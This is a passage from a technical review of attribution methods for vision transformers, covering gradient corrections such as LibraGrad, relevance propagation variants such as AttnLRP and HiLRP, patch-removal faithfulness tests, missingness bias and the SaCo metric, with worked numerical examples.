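| AG-CAM | 0.530 | **0.161** | 0.369 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| Rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |

BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM is 0.013, about an eighth of AG-CAM's lead over rollout. Su and Luo found it statistically significant, so it is probably real for this network, but it is too small to be a strong reason to choose BiCAM over AG-CAM. AG-CAM was slightly better at finding the most important patches. BiCAM's lead came from the other end of the ranking, as one would expect from a signed map, which can rank patches that count against the class below irrelevant ones. The comparison doesn't include Transformer-MM.

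Su and Luo also chose the settings whose maps best overlapped the objects. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the same removal score was 0.463 with those settings, but 0.475 with all 12 blocks and 0.490 with stronger softening.

### Weighting heads and skipping layers

*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same products as Transformer-MM but weights each head by the total size of its gradients. Large gradients therefore count twice, in the products and in the weights. In the two-head example, the gradient totals are 1.5 and 3, so the heads get weights of one third and two thirds, and the scores become 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B.

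FocusViT then adds the layers together, starting from whichever block gives the best insertion or deletion result on a validation set. This is more flexible than SkipPLUS, which always starts halfway.

It is unclear which sign the method gives the gradients. Its formulas use the gradient of the loss, and the loss normally falls as the correct class becomes more likely, so keeping only positive products would keep the evidence against the class. The signs in the example would be reversed, and only patch A would score above zero. Ali and colleagues elsewhere describe the gradients as measuring sensitivity to class scores, so the code may use class-score gradients or flip the sign, but anyone reimplementing the method from the formulas should check.

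Ali and colleagues compared FocusViT with five other methods, including rollout and Grad-CAM, on five sets of images. One measure was the correlation between the scores of groups of inputs and the change in the output when those inputs were replaced. FocusViT had the highest correlation on all five sets, but it was only 0.03 to 0.06 on four of them and 0.16 on the fifth. Even 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The test setup may partly explain these low values, since Šula got 0.31 to 0.48 for Transformer-MM with groups of 20 patches on other networks and images. The comparison also left out Transformer-MM, the method most closely related to FocusViT.

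### From attention to learned features

Šula compares his method, Feature-Gradient Attribution, against Transformer-MM. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a token as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or feature, represents one recognisable thing, such as fur or printed text. For two medical classifiers, the dictionary has 49,152 features, of which at most 128 are active in any token.

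If f lists the activations of the features and the columns of D are their directions, then the token x is approximately Df. With g as the gradient at the token, the method multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient in that feature's direction, and adds up the results:

s = Σₖ fₖ(dₖ · g) = g · (Df)

The score then controls a gate on the patch's attention. A median score leaves the attention unchanged, a very high score multiplies it by up to a fixed limit, and a very low score divides it by up to the same limit, which was 10 for ImageNet. Transformer-MM then continues as usual with the adjusted attention.

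On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, gating three layers raised SaCo from 0.250 to 0.337. SaCo ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups of patches with higher scores affect the prediction more. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, fell from 8.83 to 8.52. Results also improved on chest X-rays and endoscopy images, although the deletion improvement on the latter was not statistically significant.

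Šula argues that the benefit comes from separating a token into meaningful features, but the formula adds those features back together. Its right-hand side is the gradient times the autoencoder's reconstruction of the token, which equals gradient × token apart from the reconstruction error and a constant vector. The individual features help in inspecting a map, but the gate depends only on their sum.

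To test the role of the features, Šula shuffled the dictionary so that each activation was paired with the wrong direction. SaCo on ImageNet fell to 0.242, slightly below plain Transformer-MM, so sparse activations alone don't produce the gain. However, shuffling also turns Df into an unrelated vector, so its product with the gradient no longer estimates anything about the patch. A more informative control would compute the gate from g · x, with no autoencoder. If that did equally well, the improvement would come from adding gradient × token to Transformer-MM, and training a dictionary for each layer would be unnecessary.

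A feature's position can be misleading even when the feature is easy to recognise. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the patches where a feature is active are often not the ones that cause it to activate.

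## Correcting gradients that transformer layers distort

Gradient × embedding scores are easier to interpret when they add up to the class score, because each is then a patch's share of it. They do in a CNN built from ReLU layers, as long as the network's biases get a share too, but in a transformer the total can be far from the class score. LibraGrad, by Mehri and colleagues, changes the backward pass at the few operations that cause the mismatch.

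### Why the total is right in a ReLU network

Take a network with one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x + 1) − 4

At x = 1, the hidden unit is 3 and the output is 5. The gradient for x is 6, so gradient × input gives x a score of 6. Multiplying each bias by its gradient gives scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and −4 × 1 = −4. The three scores sum to 6 + 3 − 4 = 5, which is the output.

ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Close to a given input, a ReLU network is therefore a weighted sum of its inputs and biases, and gradient × value is exact for every term. FullGrad scores the biases as well as the inputs. Mehri and colleagues prove that its scores stay complete when layers of this kind are stacked or joined by residual additions.

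### Products, ratios and LayerNorm

Transformers also multiply and divide quantities that both depend on the input. At x = 1, the product (2x)(3x) is 6, but its slope is 12, so gradient × input gives 12, twice the output. The ratio (2x)/(3x) is 2/3 for every nonzero x, so its slope is zero and gradient × input gives 0.

Both results follow from one rule. If multiplying the input by t multiplies the output by tᵏ, then gradient × input, summed over all input entries, equals k times the output. A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, a product of two such networks has k = 2, and a ratio of two has k = 0.

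Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the tokens. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a simplified attention head, the error in the total depends on the covariance between the match scores and the tokens' content. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, since the match scores are computed from that content. GELU, the activation function in the feedforward part, also involves a product, since it multiplies x by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 1, GELU outputs 0.84, but gradient × input gives 1.08.

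LayerNorm subtracts a token's mean from each of its values and divides by their standard deviation. The token (1, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). The doubled token (2, 6) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so it also becomes (−1, 1). Because scaling the token doesn't change LayerNorm's output, the token's gradient × input scores add up to zero.

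In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance σ² before dividing. Ali and colleagues calculate that a fraction ε/(σ² + ε) of the total remains, which is about one millionth when ε = 10⁻⁶ and the variance is 1.

The sum of gradient × input at the patch embeddings has no fixed relation to the class score. It is usually nonzero, because residual connections carry tokens past the LayerNorms inside the blocks. On ViT-Large, Mehri and colleagues found that this sum differed from the class score by 13.6 on average, and by 11.4 with the biases included.

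Integrated gradients should be complete on any network, but with 50 steps from a zero baseline it still had a gap of 8.5. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability at LayerNorm. Along a straight path from an all-zero token, LayerNorm's output changes only very close to zero, so evenly spaced steps miss the change. Adding more steps hardly helps. Using a real image as the baseline usually avoids the problem because its tokens aren't all zero.

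### LibraGrad's corrections

LibraGrad leaves the forward pass alone, so the predictions stay the same. In PyTorch, the corrections need only `detach()`, which returns the same number but blocks its gradient:

```
attention = softmax(q @ k.T / 8).detach() @ v
gelu      = x * gate(x).detach()
layernorm = (x - mean(x)) / sqrt(var(x) + eps).detach()

product   = branch1 * branch2
selfgate  = 0.5 * product + (0.5 * product).detach()
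```

The first three lines hold the attention weights, the activation gate and LayerNorm's denominator constant in the backward pass. Gradients still flow through the values, x and LayerNorm's mean. The last two lines are for self-gating, where a feedforward part multiplies two branches that both depend on the input. They halve the gradient of each branch so the input's contribution isn't counted twice. A ViT-B/16 has no self-gating, but some newer vision transformers do.

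In the two small cases, halving the gradient lowers the score for (2x)(3x) from 12 to 6, and treating the denominator as constant raises the score for (2x)/(3x) from 0 to 2/3, so both scores now match the output. Across a whole transformer, the corrected backward pass uses only fixed matrices and biases, which makes FullGrad complete. Mehri and colleagues measured a gap of 0.0 on all seven models for which they report it.

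They also tested whether the corrected maps rank patches better. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they removed patch tokens from a ViT-B in order, highest score first, and recorded how often the classifier kept its original prediction. The results below are 100 minus the average percentage of predictions kept, so higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary gradients | Corrected gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
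| Random order | 26.5 | – |
| Input × Grad | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| HiResCAM | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| Transformer-MM | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | **63.1** |

FullGrad+ adds the bias scores to gradient × token maps from every layer. It scores well below Transformer-MM with ordinary gradients but slightly above it with corrected ones. This supports the claim that good gradients make special attention methods unnecessary, although AttCAT, which uses attention, scored 63.5 with corrected gradients.

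Correcting Input × Grad helped much less, and the result was still below the 44.6 for plain attention weights. The correction often improves scores, but on MURA, a set of bone X-rays, it made Input × Grad worse, from 25.5 to 21.6.

The LayerNorm correction matters most. On EVA2-S, a vision transformer with self-gating, FullGrad+ scored 48.0 with ordinary gradients and 71.7 with all corrections. Without the LayerNorm correction it scored 49.9, so the other corrections together added only 1.9. Leaving out only the attention correction gave 65.2, and leaving out only the activation correction gave 71.6. Leaving out both the attention and LayerNorm corrections gave 61.2, which is better than leaving out LayerNorm's alone. The errors seem to partly offset each other, so an implementation missing one correction can do worse than one missing two.

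### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) leads to similar corrections by a different method. It treats the class score as a total amount of "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time. If two inputs add 4 and 2 to a unit whose value is 6, they receive two thirds and one third of that unit's relevance. For linear layers, this is the same as gradient × input.

Ali and colleagues use this equivalence to adapt LRP to transformers. They hold the attention weights and LayerNorm's denominator constant and run ordinary gradient × input. Later papers call this CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations left out the rule for activation functions in the feedforward layers. LibraGrad includes that rule and also uses the corrected gradients in other methods,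 such as Grad-CAM.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the fixed denominator but let relevance flow through the attention weights too. Each product of an attention weight and a value gives half its relevance to the weight and half to the value. The weight's half then goes back through the softmax to the match scores, and from there to the queries and keys. If match score xᵢ produced weight sᵢ, and Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight, the match score receives

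xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Suppose the match scores are 1 and 0, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the weights have relevances of 3 and 1. The first match score then gets a relevance of 1 × (3 − 0.73 × 4) = 0.08 and the second gets 0, so almost all of the 4 units of relevance are lost.

Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a built-in bias of the softmax, which outputs equal weights even when every match score is zero. This interpretation is reasonable, but it means the scores in the map no longer add up to the class score.

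For vision transformers they also recommend the γ-rule, which gives positive weights extra influence in linear layers. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 adds up contributions of 3 and −2, both from positive inputs. The plain rule gives these inputs scores of 3 and −2. With γ = 1, the positive contribution counts double, so the scores become 6/4 = 1.5 and −2/4 = −0.5. They still sum to 1, but both are smaller in magnitude.

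Achtibat and colleagues scored methods on a ViT-B/16 by the area between two removal curves, one with the least relevant parts removed first and one with the most relevant removed first (higher is better). Input × Grad scored 0.80. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the plain rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule. AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the softmax, scored 6.19 with the γ-rule. Most of the improvement therefore came from the γ-rule, and very little from the softmax step.

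In the same test, Transformer-MM scored only 2.60, far below AttnLRP. Mehri and colleagues found the opposite ranking on their ViT-B, with 58.2 for Transformer-MM and 38.5 for AttnLRP. The disagreement may arise partly because the two tests remove parts of the image differently, and Mehri and colleagues' results count only removal that starts with the most influential parts. The choice of γ may also contribute, since Achtibat and colleagues say that accurate maps for vision transformers depend on adjusting it.

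### HiLRP and newer architectures

Many newer vision transformers don't keep the same grid of patches throughout. Swin, for example, restricts attention to small windows and repeatedly merges groups of four neighbouring tokens. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extend relevance propagation to such networks by sorting their operations into four types:

| Type | Examples | Treatment in the backward pass |
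| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map | Value projection, patch merging | Share relevance by contribution, using the γ-rule |
| Product of two input-dependent factors | Attention weights × values | Hold one factor constant |
| Normalisation or gate | LayerNorm, softmax | Hold the denominator or gate constant |
| Rearrangement | Splitting into windows, shifting | Copy relevance back to where it came from |

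Patch merging joins four tokens into one long list and multiplies it by a matrix, so it needs no rule of its own. If each step preserves the total, a chain of steps does too, so a new architecture needs a new rule only if it contains a fifth type of operation.

HiLRP holds attention weights constant by default. In an ablation, this rule kept 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29. Yet on ViT-B, AttnLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 78% of images, compared with 70% for HiLRP. On DeiT-B, which has nearly the same architecture but different training, HiLRP did better, with 90% compared with 84% for AttnLRP. The full benchmark used 100 images, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

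HiLRP also works with outputs other than class scores. Nishankar and colleagues used it to explain how CLIP, a model trained on images and text, scores the match between an image and a caption. The score is a cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of two vectors, so the total would again fall to zero unless the code holds that denominator constant.

### A map can sum to zero and look right

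The HiLRP paper's most practical finding is a bug that produces no error message. The popular image-model library timm defines its own normalisation layers, and code that corrects only the standard LayerNorm can miss them. Missing even one layer reduces the relevance passing through it to zero.

Nishankar and colleagues show the effect of applying AttnLRP to newer architectures without rules for some of their layers. "Hits" is the percentage of images where the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. "Total" is the sum of the scores divided by the class score, and its ideal value is 1.

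| Network | AttnLRP hits | AttnLRP total | HiLRP hits | HiLRP total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B | 98% | 3.08 | 96% | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 80% | 0.00 | 98% | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 84% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 93% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 89% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.16 |

Scores of 5, −3 and −2 add up to zero but still have a clear maximum. Min-max scaling turns them into a normal-looking heatmap, and a test that checks only the brightest pixel can't detect that the total is zero. The ranking may still be useful, but the scores can't be shares of the class score. HiLRP's software stops if any normalisation layer runs without its correction. Anyone using another implementation can print the total score at several depths and look for a sudden drop to zero.

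HiLRP's own totals are far from 1, and on EfficientViT-B1 only 13% of the class score reaches the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only for tokens, and attribute the deviation at the pixels to the γ-rule in the patch embedding and early convolutions. On EfficientViT-B2, the total also depends strongly on γ, which the theory doesn't determine.

The high hit rates are also weak evidence, because most of the objects are large and near the centre. A fixed blob in the middle of every image beat all the methods on two other measures of overlap.

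Shapley values, which average a region's effect on the output over many orders of adding the regions, provide a more informative comparison. On 50 images, HiLRP's rank correlation with estimated Shapley values was 0.53 on Swin-T and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM was about as good on Swin-T, at 0.52, but reached only 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2. Integrated gradients scored 0.19 on Swin-T and 0.28 on EfficientViT-B2. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, so it can't show whether fixing attention was better than using the softmax rule.

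Nishankar and colleagues also tried Faithfulness Correlation, which correlates the importance scores of masked regions with the resulting change in output. Across 118 combinations of model and method, the average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09. They conclude that the measure can't separate the methods, because the correlation typically varied by 0.23 between images. That conclusion is a little too strong, since averaging over 100 images reduces the uncertainty in each average to about 0.02. Some of the differences may be real, though all the correlations are very weak.

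Another test checked whether the maps move with the image when it is shifted. HiLRP's map provably does if every layer's tokens move exactly with the image. Swin meets this condition only approximately because its windows stay in fixed positions. Shifting images by whole windows on Swin-T made the forward pass drift by 0.07. HiLRP's maps kept a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the originals, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

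The consistency of HiLRP's maps fell as the forward drift grew, as it should if the maps follow the network's computation. But the test mainly shows that HiLRP is stable, because a drawing of the image's edges would also move with the image.

### What fixed attention leaves out

Holding attention weights constant ignores how the patches determined those weights. Suppose a dog's face adds 10 to the class score per unit of attention from the class token. Without a leash elsewhere in the image, the face gets an attention weight of 0.1 and the score is 1. Adding the leash changes the class token's query, which raises the weight to 0.9 and the score to 9. A fixed-attention rule assigns all 9 points to the face and none to the leash, although removing the leash would lower the score by 8.

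This follows from the method, since Ali and colleagues' rule gives queries zero relevance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes such rules as conditioning on the forward pass. These rules show what the model used from each patch given its attention weights, but not why the weights had those values.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, treat each layer as multiplying its input by a matrix that depends on that input. The gradient is then the matrix plus a term for how the matrix would change with the input. They argue that leaving out the second term can be an advantage, because it can be large even when the matrix hardly varies, just as a tiny ripple in a function can have a steep slope.

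DAVE drops the second term and averages what remains over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. In one illustration, rotating the image by 5 degrees and shifting it slightly changed which features AttnLRP highlighted, while DAVE's map stayed consistent. The averaging also restores some information about how attention responds to the image, because each copy has its own attention weights.

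The best direct comparison of the two rules is on text. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares each rule's scores with the effect of removing one token at a time from BERT's input. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for fixed attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Fixing attention helped most in the middle and later layers, but AttnLRP's rule could be better in early ones.

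So a more complete account of attention doesn't automatically give better scores. The softmax rule uses the slope at the current match scores, which You and colleagues note can be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. But an average correlation can hide cases like the leash. Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP's top-scoring token in Mixtral was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. Mixtral is a language model that also uses softmax to select which parts of the network process each token. Fixed attention is a reasonable default for an ordinary vision transformer, but a low score under this rule is weak evidence that a patch didn't matter.

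### Complete scores can still be wrong

Giving each of the 196 patches 1/196 of the class score produces a map that is complete but contains no information about which patches matter. Achtibat and colleagues accept that a faithful decomposition must also resemble the function it explains.

FullGrad can fail in a less obvious way. The saturation example min(1, x₁ + x₂) can be written as a ReLU network:

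f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 1), the ReLU outputs zero, and the whole output comes from the bias of 1. FullGrad gives that bias a score of 1 and each input a score of 0. The scores add up to the output, but they leave out the inputs' joint contribution, as the plain gradient does.

Completeness also depends on which inputs receive relevance. A patch embedding includes a position vector, and *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers break conservation by overlooking positional information. The class token's embedding can also receive relevance but is not on the patch grid, so the 196 displayed scores may not add up to the class score even when the full calculation is exact.

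LibraGrad's benefit probably comes mostly from removing LayerNorm's distortion of the gradients. Mehri and colleagues' results suggest that completeness isn't the main reason it works. FullGrad+ isn't complete even with corrected gradients, because it counts the same evidence at several layers, yet it did far better than corrected Input × Grad. Its bias scores are needed in theory for an exact total, but removing them lowered its result on EVA2-S only from 71.7 to 71.5.

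Even the order of multiplication can change a complete map. You et al. consider x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, AttnLRP's halving rule assigns the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Both networks compute the same function, and both sets of scores add up to 24.

Ordinary gradient × input gives each of the three inputs a score of 24. The scores total 72, three times the output, but each one correctly predicts how much the output drops when that input is set to zero. No method can match all three of these drops and also have its scores add up to 24. For patches that work together in this way, whoever uses the scores has to choose whether they should predict the effect of removing one patch or divide up the class score.

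## Testing the scores by removing patches

If a patch score is supposed to predict the effect of removing the patch, the obvious check is to remove patches and run the classifier again. The deletion and insertion tests do this for a whole ranking of patches. They need only forward passes, with no labels or object outlines, and many comparisons of attribution methods rely on them. But something must replace each removed patch in the image, and the results depend heavily on the replacement.

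### The deletion and insertion tests

For one image and K steps, the deletion test works like this:

```
c = predicted class for the intact image
order = patches sorted by score, highest first, ties in random order
p[0] = probability of c for the intact image
for k = 1 to K:
    remove the next 1/K of the patches in the order
    p[k] = probability of c
area = mean of p[0], p[1], ..., p[K]
```

The mean approximates the area under the curve of probability against the fraction removed. Suppose an image has four patches, and removing them in the map's order takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area is 1.7/5 = 0.34. If a random order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its area is 0.54. A lower area is better. The insertion test starts with every patch removed and restores them in the same order, so a higher area is better in that test.

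Step sizes vary between papers. Su and Luo remove the 196 patches one at a time. Poolpol and colleagues remove 5% per step, so the order within each 5% doesn't affect the result. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) changes 224 pixels per step. A patch has 256 pixels, so these steps don't line up with whole patches, and the smooth enlargement of the map also affects the order.

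Random tie-breaking matters for methods like Grad-CAM, which sets all negative scores to zero. A sorting routine that keeps ties in their original order will remove the patches tied at zero row by row from the top of the image.

Some researchers record the class score, or the accuracy over many images, instead of the probability. The measurement should be for the class that the map explains. If an image is misclassified, a map of the predicted class could look bad when tested against the probability of the correct class, even if the map is faithful.

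The area also depends on where the curve starts. An image with an initial probability of 0.5 will usually have a smaller area than one that starts at 0.99, regardless of the map. Areas are therefore comparable only between maps tested with the same classifier, the same images and the same kind of removal.

The area under the curve also doesn't show its shape. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports an early form of the deletion test, called pixel-flipping, on two CNNs. Removing pixels in the order ranked by integrated gradients weakened the prediction fastest at first, but the effect then stagnated. The area depends only on the order in which patches are removed, so scores of 100, 2 and 1 give the same area as scores of 3, 2 and 1, and a good result doesn't show that the sizes of the scores mean anything.

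Su and Luo also remove patches in the opposite order, lowest score first. This is the insertion test run backwards, because the image contains the top 46 patches after the lowest 150 are removed, just as it does after 46 are inserted. If both tests replace patches in the same way, they give equal areas. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area then gives a score that is zero on average for random maps, so it is easier to interpret than either area alone.

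The random baseline should be averaged over several random orders. Even then, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because following a heatmap tends to remove patches in clumps, while a random order leaves scattered holes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that removing isolated pixels hurts the prediction regardless of the information they contained. A heatmap from another image has similar clumps, so it makes a useful second baseline.

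### What filling in a patch does

A CNN needs a complete grid of pixels, so researchers usually fill the removed patches with black, an average colour or a blurred copy of the image. The classifier has rarely seen such images in training, and the fill itself can change its output.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out patches in a photo of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 misclassified the photo whether they removed the most salient patches, the least salient or a random selection, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". When they blacked out a random half of the patches in many photos, the model's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They call this missingness bias.

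The bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues tested four sets of patch importance maps on a ResNet-50. Three came from LIME, which blacks out random sets of patches and fits a linear model to the results. These were made for the ResNet itself, a second copy trained from a different starting point, and a vision transformer. The fourth set was random. Removing the top-ranked patches changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate for all four sets.

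The fill can also favour one attribution method over another, even in a linear model. In the earlier example, where the score is 5a + b with a = 0.1 and b = 3, setting a to zero lowers the score by 0.5 and setting b to zero lowers it by 3. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by an average of 2.5 when added to a and 0.5 when added to b. So b appears more important when the test uses zeros, and a when it uses noise. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that for linear models, gradient × input gives the best possible deletion score with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best possible score with uniform noise.

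Picard and colleagues then compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using 11 fills. The deletion ranking changed a lot from fill to fill, and they saw similar instability on a vision transformer. The insertion ranking was steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images whose internal features in the network were abnormally far from those of the nearest training image. They suggest that insertion gives higher scores to maps that quickly bring the image back to normal. If so, the steadier ranking isn't evidence that insertion measures faithfulness better.

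None of the usual ways to fill in removed patches solves the problem. Those that removed more information also produced more abnormal images. Blurring makes the image less abnormal, but Jain and colleagues could often still recognise a completely blurred photo. Generative models can fill the gap with something realistic, but they can also put back the feature being tested. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model will replace the snow with more snow, and the snow will seem not to matter in the test.

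### Removing a patch from the computation

A vision transformer processes a set of tokens, so it doesn't need a complete grid of patches. Attention masking removes patches by setting their match scores to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of every block. Their attention weights become exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. If a token attends to three patches with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first patch changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

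The masking has to start in the first block. If it applied only to the last block, other tokens would already contain information from the removed patches.

Dropping the tokens before the first block has the same effect in a standard vision transformer and saves computation. The code has to add the position vectors before it drops anything, or the remaining patches will get the wrong positions. Architectures such as Swin need more work because they merge neighbouring patches on a grid.

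Jain and colleagues tested token dropping on ViT-S, a small vision transformer. With patches missing, the network still predicted "flatworm" or a reasonable alternative such as "sea slug". Over many images, its predictions stayed spread across the classes. Token dropping also made the LIME comparison informative. Removing patches according to the network's own maps changed its predictions fastest, followed by maps from a second copy of the same architecture, while random maps and the ResNet's maps changed few predictions. Painting patches black caused far less bias in ViT-S than in the ResNet, but dropping tokens caused even less.

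*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples and concludes that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias, which is probably too strong. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) measured the bias of a ViT-B/16 by comparing how often it predicted each class before and after they removed random patches. Zero means the frequencies didn't change. On one of their three medical image datasets, the bias was 0.170 with black patches, 0.150 with attention masking and 0.097 with patches of the average colour.

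Some of that shift may be correct, because removing patches at random will sometimes remove the disease, and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer. But Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that the classifier labels healthy once black patches cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. Attention masking is the best default for a vision transformer, but it's worth checking how the frequency of each predicted class changes when half of the patches are missing.

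Before token dropping was an option, the main way to handle unfamiliar images was to retrain. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2018. It removes the top-ranked pixels throughout the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how much accuracy drops. The altered images are familiar to the new network, but training it takes a lot of compute, and the result describes that network instead of the one the maps were meant to explain. Jain and colleagues retrained a ViT-S with half of its tokens missing and found that removing patches affected it much as it affected the original. ROAR is therefore mostly of historical interest for vision transformers.

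### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues' study from September 2026 shows how much the kind of removal matters. They used 1,022 scans, each of one breast, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They split the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier runs a pretrained vision transformer on each slice of a scan and combines the slices with a second transformer.

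They compared seven methods: last-layer attention, attention rollout, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and three that weight attention by gradients (Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR). To remove patches, they either replaced them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or used attention masking. Black and white were set to −10 and 10 on a standardised scale, outside the range of values in the test scans.

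Here are the deletion areas for the five methods that explain a particular class, averaged over the three classes (lower is better):

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | **0.332** | **0.323** | **0.336** |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | **0.346** | 0.342 | 0.327 | **0.336** |
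| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (L1 version) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(Poolpol and colleagues give two different values for GMAR with attention masking, and the lower one is identical to Grad-SAM's.)

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats random order by only 0.008, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the same maps on the same classifier beat random order by 0.176. Someone who tested only with black patches might have concluded that all five methods were worthless.

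The black results are all between 0.346 and 0.358, and they may be this close together because the patches overwhelm the classifier. If the recorded confidence was for each scan's true class, a classifier that ignored its input would score exactly 1/3 on this average, since its three class probabilities add up to one.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but their deletion results show this less clearly than the abstract suggests. With all three fills, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places and HiResCAM comes last among the five. The gap between the methods and random order changes most.

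The insertion test with attention masking gave similar results. Grad-CAM scored 0.637, Gradient Attention Rollout 0.621 and random order 0.505 (higher is better). Random order scored 0.512 in the deletion test, and the two scores should be about equal because both tests keep random subsets of patches. A large gap would suggest that the tests filled removed patches differently or that there was a bug. When Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30% of removals in the deletion test, Gradient Attention Rollout (0.110) did better than Grad-CAM (0.117), since lower is better in that test.

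Last-layer attention and plain rollout ignore the class, so comparing them with class-specific maps isn't entirely fair. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random order, and Gradient Attention Rollout's rose to 0.409. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and rollout 0.413. The researchers take this as a sign that class-specific methods do better partly because they know which class to explain.

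That is plausible, but the averaged versions also replaced ReLU with absolute gradients, which discards the sign. The study doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, and HiResCAM's score barely changed when both were applied, from 0.417 to 0.421.

The classifier's accuracy was only 0.57, and it found only 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should describe a classifier faithfully even if the classifier is poor. That is right as a definition of faithfulness, but a weak classifier may rely on diffuse or accidental evidence, so different methods might do best on a stronger one. The study used only 116 test scans and one architecture, so it is better evidence about how to run the test than about which method to use.

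### SaCo

A deletion test removes the lowest-ranked patches last, when almost everything else in the image is already gone. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) object that this mixes up the effects of different patches and that the test ignores the sizes of the scores. They propose the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo) instead.

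SaCo sorts the pixels by score, splits them into equal groups (ten in the main experiments) and adds up the scores in each group. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the others intact, and records how far the probability of the predicted class drops. For each pair of groups, it adds the difference between their scores if the higher-scoring group caused at least as large a drop, and subtracts it otherwise. Finally, it divides the total by the sum of all the differences.

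Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them causes drops of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05:

| Pair of scores | Difference | Drops | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.4 (wrong order) | −0.3 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.05 (right order) | +0.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.05 (right order) | +0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.4 and the differences to 1, so SaCo is 0.4. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random maps average zero. Multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change SaCo, so min-max scaling doesn't either.

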